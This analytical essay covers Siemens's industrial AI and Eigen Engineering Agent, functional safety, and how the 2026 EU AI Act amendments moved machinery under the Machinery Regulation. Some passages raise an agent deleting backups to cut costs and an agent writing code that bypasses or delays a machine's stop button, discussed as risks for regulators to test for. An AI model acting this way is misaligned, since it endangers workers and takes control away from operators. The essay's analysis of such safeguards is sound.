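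In *ET in Dialogue* (Koerte, 2026), Siemens's technology chief, Peter Koerte, says industrial AI differs from ordinary AI in three ways. It improves physical infrastructure. It is often critical to an operation, so it "must not hallucinate". And it learns from engineering and production data, which developers can't simply download from the internet. The last difference is also a sales argument, since Siemens has a lot of this data. Other Siemens executives make the same distinction. In *Making AI real*, for example, Neike (2026) subtitled his slides for the Hannover Messe trade fair "From general purpose to industrial purpose". Siemens's Japanese competitor Hitachi also makes this distinction, according to Technology Magazine's *Hitachi Leaders' Outlook on the Reality of Industrial AI*, which warns that hallucinations can damage equipment worth millions of dollars.

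Busch told The Verge that Siemens takes other companies' large language models, rather than building its own, and trains them further on machine data and records of past repairs. He said this raises their success rate from 60–70% to about 95–98%. If a factory had 200 faults a day, a 98% success rate would still leave four wrong answers. The model therefore can't meet the "must not hallucinate" requirement alone, so the requirement has to apply to the whole factory system.

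Busch also said that a company sending out an agent must be sure "it does what you want it to do". That is a fair short statement of the alignment problem, although he was talking about mistakes, not agents that work against their operators.

### An agent that writes programs for machines

In August 2026 Busch said that AI on the shop floor "has to be deterministic", according to Washington AI Network's *Siemens AG CEO Roland Busch is Racing to Build AI’s Physical Foundation*. A deterministic system always gives the same result for the same input, but that result can be wrong. If a deterministic camera system mistakes a glove for an empty tray, it will repeat the mistake whenever it gets the same image. Training a language model on industrial data, as Busch recommends, should make it more accurate but doesn't by itself make it deterministic.

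Siemens's Eigen Engineering Agent may offer a way around this problem. The agent writes code for programmable logic controllers, the rugged computers that run machines. It may write a different program each time an engineer asks, but the engineer can test the finished program before using it, and the controller runs it predictably.

Siemens (2026) launched the agent at Hannover Messe on 20 April, after trials with more than 100 companies in 19 countries. The agent plans a task, writes the code, configures the devices and keeps revising until the result meets "pre-defined performance benchmarks". In Busch's example, it takes a simple prompt and programs a robot to weld a car door. Siemens claims that the agent works two to five times faster than people working by hand, with up to 80% higher "solution quality", but doesn't explain how it measured quality.

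Busch calls the agent "the first true AI colleague for automation engineers", according to Business Chief's *Why Siemens's CEO Thinks AI Will Shape Company Operations*. In its announcement, Siemens doesn't name anyone who has to approve the code before a machine runs it, or say whether the agent can edit the programs that stop a machine in an emergency. The agent checks its own work against the benchmarks, so it could make the same kind of mistake as the agent that cut a storage bill by deleting backups.

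Busch also wants agents to supervise production lines. An agent would diagnose a fault and might fix it through software, while a worker wearing smart glasses followed its instructions to clear a blockage or change a part. The AI would direct the person, which reverses the usual picture of human oversight. The worker could refuse a bad instruction only if they recognised it as bad, and Busch promotes the system as helping people fix things "even if you don't know all the details".

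### How functional safety works

Siemens's attitude to hallucination fits an older engineering practice called functional safety, which deals with protection that depends on a control system working correctly. For example, a scanner that stops a robot when somebody comes near protects people only if the scanner, the controller and the brakes all work, whereas a steel fence protects them without any control system.

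Engineers start with a defined use, such as one robot arm loading one press. They list what could hurt someone, including foreseeable misuse, and judge how severe and how likely each injury is. They remove hazards where they can, perhaps by slowing the arm, and guard against the rest. When a guard depends on a control system, they set a limit on how often that system may fail dangerously and test whether it meets the limit. They repeat the process if the machine or its use changes.

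Suppose somebody walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres a second, and the scanner and brakes together need half a second to stop the arm. The person covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the scanner has to detect them before they get that close. Now suppose the factory is considering an AI camera to detect people, and workers approach the arm 5,000 times a year (20 times a day, 250 days a year).

| Protection (invented figures) | Missed approaches per year |
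|---|---|
| AI camera that detects 98% of people | 100 |
| AI camera that detects 99.9% of people | 5 |
| The 98% camera, plus a separate scanner that misses one approach in 100,000 | 0.001 |

A 98% success rate may be good for diagnosing faults, but it's terrible for protecting people. With the separate scanner, the camera can be wrong 100 times a year and almost never hurt anyone. (The last figure assumes that the camera and scanner fail independently. If steam could blind both at once, the real figure would be much worse.)

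This approach is attractive for AI because it limits the damage from a bad decision without anyone having to understand how the model reached it. But it depends on knowing what the machine is for. An engineer can list the hazards of an arm that loads a press, but not those of a general agent that may write welding code today and rearrange the production schedule tomorrow.

Functional safety also treats failures as faults, which happen at some rate whatever the operator does. That assumption works for the robot arm, but an agent that writes the arm's program might plan a way to bypass the stop button. It therefore matters whether Eigen can edit anything the stop circuit depends on.

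### From a newspaper interview to a change in the law

The public campaign had begun by July 2025, when Busch and Christian Klein, chief executive of the software company SAP, criticised EU rules in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung. Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025) quotes Busch as calling the AI Act "one of the key reasons why Europe is falling behind". He called the Data Act, a separate law on how companies share data, "toxic". Both men wanted Europe to reform its data rules before spending heavily on data centres, according to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*.

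In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that would delay the rules for high-risk AI by up to 16 months, but Busch thought this was far too little.

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections, and the Act applies much less directly to products in Section B. Trade associations wanted to move the product laws in Section A to Section B. The European Parliament adopted that position on 26 March 2026, according to *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* by ZVEI, which represents Germany's electrical and digital industry. ZVEI counted 48 associations supporting this change. In *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the European association for the technology industry, reported over 50 signatures on its own joint letter.

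The campaign was most visible at Hannover Messe in April. Many business owners there appealed to the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, to stop new regulation, according to a WirtschaftsWoche report cited in Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026). On 19 April, Merz promised to push to free industrial AI from the EU's "overly restrictive straitjacket".

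Busch then said that most of Siemens's €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden, according to The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026). He also said Siemens would put the US and China first if the EU didn't change its rules.

The sum is small next to Siemens's research budget. Busch had told shareholders that Siemens would spend it over three years, which is about €330 million a year, or roughly 6% of the $6.5 billion that he says the company spends annually on research and development. The United States is also Siemens's biggest market, so much of the money might have gone there under any rules. Busch's warning is therefore weak evidence of how much investment the AI Act was driving away, though it is good evidence of what Siemens wanted from Brussels.

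Despite Merz's support, EU member states on 23 April rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI and headed for a conflict with Parliament, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April, but disagreement over Annex I delayed it (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The deal they reached overnight on 6–7 May moved machinery to Section B and left the other product laws in Section A.

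Parliament held its first-reading vote on 16 June, the EU published the law on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

### What the move to Section B changed

The AI Act treats AI in a product as high-risk mainly when the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and the law covering that product requires an outside assessment. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, gives examples of AI that affects a machine's safety, including a vision system that detects people and a device that prevents collisions.

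Under Section A, a maker of such a machine had to comply with both the AI Act and machinery law. The maker might have needed one conformity assessment for the AI component and another for the whole machine. In a conformity assessment, a maker shows that a product meets legal requirements before selling it. Makers can do some assessments themselves, while others need an independent organisation called a notified body.

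Under Section B, only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to the machine. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules the Commission adopts under powers lawmakers have given it.

| | Section A | Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the AI requirements | The AI Act | The Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has amended it |
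| Conformity assessment | Potentially two | One, under machinery law |
| Start of the AI requirements | 2 August 2028 | By 2 August 2028 |

The dates match because the same law postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in all Annex I products. The Machinery Regulation takes effect earlier, on 20 January 2027, and already covers software, autonomous systems and cybersecurity. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can get a presumption of conformity by following the AI Act's harmonised standards, if they are ready. The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) point out that without any standards, the manufacturer still has to assess the risks using the state of the art.

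The new law also narrows the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the maker, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only automates a task or improves performance doesn't count. This puts functional safety's idea of a defined use into law. Letting the maker determine the purpose is a weakness, but a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

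### Human oversight and general-purpose models

"Exemption" is a slightly misleading word for the change, because the Commission's new requirements for machinery must "reflect" the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Commission must also carry over four other articles, on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

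The AI Act's human oversight rule requires makers to design a system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The maker of a driverless forklift, for instance, should still have to provide a way for a supervisor to halt it. But the word "reflect" lets the Commission either copy the rule word for word or adapt it to machines, perhaps by accepting an automatic stop where no person could react in time. EUROGIP says the effect will depend on what the Commission writes, and as of early December 2026 the outcome was still unknown.

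Article 26 of the AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Lawmakers didn't include it among the provisions that the Commission has to carry over into machinery law, and this omission could matter. Workplace safety law gives factory owners other duties, so they can't ignore a dangerous machine. But machinery law might require a stop button without the AI Act's requirement that a competent person be there to press it.

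If Siemens builds a factory agent on a frontier lab's language model, the lab still has its own obligations under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. If the model is among the most capable, these include duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, which is the part of the Act that comes closest to addressing loss of control. But these duties fall on the lab, which may know little about the factory that uses its model.

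Some factory AI also remains directly under the AI Act. The Act separately lists employee monitoring as a high-risk use, so a camera system that rates how fast people work would still have to meet the Act's requirements.

### €600,000 or €23,850?

Estimates of what machine makers would save differ enormously, mostly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
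| Up to €600,000 | DIGITALEUROPE | Duplicated costs in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized company |
| Up to €319,000 | The Commission, as quoted by ZVEI | Extra costs for one high-risk AI product |
| €23,850 to €40,400 | The Commission, as quoted by ZVEI | Extra costs for one product if the maker can reuse tools such as its risk management system |
| €30 billion | ZVEI | The cost of the old arrangement over five years |

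The largest per-company and per-product figures are compatible. The Commission estimates that a company with two high-risk products could spend up to €638,000 if it had to build everything from scratch. At €40,400 per product, a company would need about 15 products to reach €600,000. The main disagreement is therefore about how much of the work a company has already done.

Machine makers have usually done much of the compliance work already, because machinery law requires them to assess risks and keep technical records. This creates a problem for the industry's argument, because the more the AI Act duplicates machinery law, the more existing work manufacturers should be able to reuse, and the closer their costs should be to the lower estimate. ZVEI replies that the true costs are probably higher than the Commission thinks, and that the AI Act's provisions for combining assessments don't work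 well in practice because too few notified bodies have approval to use them.

ZVEI's point about sales volumes is more persuasive. A specialist manufacturer might sell 50 units of a machine. At €40,400, compliance would add €808 to the cost of each one, and at €319,000 it would add €6,380. For a consumer product that sold 100,000 units, the higher amount would add only about €3 per unit. Even a moderate fixed cost can therefore discourage manufacturers from using AI in machines that few customers buy.

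DIGITALEUROPE's estimate comes from a March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which is linked to a venture capital firm. That link doesn't make the estimate wrong. However, "up to" and "typical" don't fit well together, since a typical company won't pay the maximum. ZVEI doesn't explain how it calculated its €30 billion figure. At €319,000 per product, that total would require about 94,000 high-risk products, and at €40,400 it would require about 743,000.

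Machine makers will save only the cost of duplicated requirements, which nobody can calculate until the Commission has written the new rules. None of these figures measures that saving, because the AI requirements are due to return through machinery law, and meeting them will cost money too.

### Safety gaps and double regulation

In its paper, ZVEI responds to several objections to the move, including that it would lower protection, leave a regulatory vacuum and fragment a law meant to apply across all sectors. ZVEI says these objections rest on a misunderstanding, because the requirements stay and only the legal route changes. Cars and aircraft are already regulated this way. ZVEI also thinks the old system was itself fragmented, since a manufacturer could face two overlapping procedures and national authorities could interpret the rules differently.

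Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 partly supports both sides. Lawmakers say in its preamble that the AI Act's requirements deal with risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour, and complement product laws "without duplicating them". They later say that applying both laws to machinery "might lead to overlaps". Both statements can be true if the requirements differ but the paperwork overlaps. In that case, a combined assessment could have solved much of the problem without moving machinery.

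The worry about a vacuum arises because the AI requirements for machinery now depend on the Commission finishing its delegated acts on time. They are due on 2 August 2028, the same day as those for other products, but if machinery had stayed in Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have applied automatically on that date. If the Commission is a year late, a new machine with a high-risk vision system will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements, but nothing written specifically for high-risk AI. This is a realistic concern, since the standards for the AI Act are late.

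The industry has a good reply. Under the old system, manufacturers often couldn't assess their own products because harmonised standards were missing, and there weren't enough notified bodies to do it for them. A strict rule doesn't protect workers very well if nobody has the capacity to check compliance, and it may keep safer machines off the market. For example, an AI camera could prevent an injury by detecting a person behind a pallet whom an ordinary scanner would miss.

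ZVEI presents the return of self-assessment as an advantage because it lowers costs. Self-assessment also means fewer independent checks, though the Machinery Regulation still requires a notified body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Those bodies will need people who understand AI. Under the new law, organisations applying to assess products under the AI Act must refer to a list of technologies that includes "Agentic AI". The accompanying list of products no longer includes machinery, so a machinery assessor won't necessarily have to show expertise in agents.

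The move makes less difference to the risk from an agent that resists control. Functional safety standards, machinery law and the AI Act's oversight rules would all require some way to stop a dangerous machine, but none of them clearly requires a test of whether an agent would try to prevent the stop. The Commission could add such a test when it writes the new requirements. A manufacturer might have to show that the AI can't edit the safety program, change who has access to it or delay a stop command. This would fit the work of engineers who already test machine guards.

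### Why machinery and not medical devices?

Siemens's distinction between industrial and consumer AI explains only part of the exemption. Busch complained that the AI Act treats industrial AI like consumer applications, but the Act sorts AI by the risk of its use. It sets stricter rules for a system that keeps a robot from crushing somebody than for a chatbot that suggests recipes. If AI in factories must not hallucinate, that is a reason for strict requirements. It supports exempting machinery from the Act only if machinery law already imposes such requirements or soon will.

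Lawmakers relied on that second claim, justifying the change by the "specific nature of machinery", the risk of overlap and the need for simpler rules. The distinction was still politically useful because it gave Merz a short phrase for the AI he wanted to free from regulation and made the request sound narrower than a general attack on the AI Act. The idea of treating AI differently by setting was also familiar, because IBM had argued for years that governments should regulate uses of AI.

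Medical devices are the best test of the competing explanations. They aren't consumer chatbots either, and Siemens's own definition of industrial AI includes healthcare. Device makers complained of the same double regulation, and DIGITALEUROPE says that 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized. The Commission had even proposed moving medical devices to Section B. Yet they stayed in Section A, along with radio equipment. Those products got only a weaker concession, which lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where a product's own law offers equivalent protection.

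Neither cost nor the industrial label explains why machinery was moved and medical devices were not. German politics is a plausible reason, because machine building is central to Germany's economy and Merz had made a public promise at its main trade fair. Another possible reason is that moving machinery was less risky, because the Machinery Regulation dates from 2023 and already deals with autonomous systems.

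The timing also limits how much credit Busch and Merz can get. Parliament adopted its position more than three weeks before they spoke in Hannover, so their speeches can't have caused it. The speeches may have influenced the member states, but those states rejected concessions four days after Merz spoke and accepted a narrower version two weeks later. The public record doesn't show who changed their mind or what they got in return. The change to machinery law seems to have come from the negotiations rather than the Commission. The title of the Commission's proposal, as given in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), lists two laws to amend, and the final title adds the Machinery Regulation.

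Most likely, trade associations supplied a workable legal request, Parliament adopted it, and German pressure helped keep the machinery exemption in the compromise. Siemens's account of industrial AI made the request easier to defend, but probably didn't decide the outcome. Those involved could support the exemption without taking a view on when AGI would arrive.

In a position paper dated 22 June 2026, more than six weeks after the deal on machinery, Siemens (2026) was still asking the EU to exclude dealings between businesses from the Data Act. It argued that the law is based on the logic of consumer protection and could force manufacturers to reveal trade secrets. Much of Busch's complaint in Hannover had also been about data, which moving machinery to Section B did not address. WirtschaftsWoche asked whether the deal would be a breakthrough for Europe's industrial AI or only the end of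 a convenient excuse. Where Siemens spends the rest of its €1 billion could partly answer this, although the company can still blame the Data Act.
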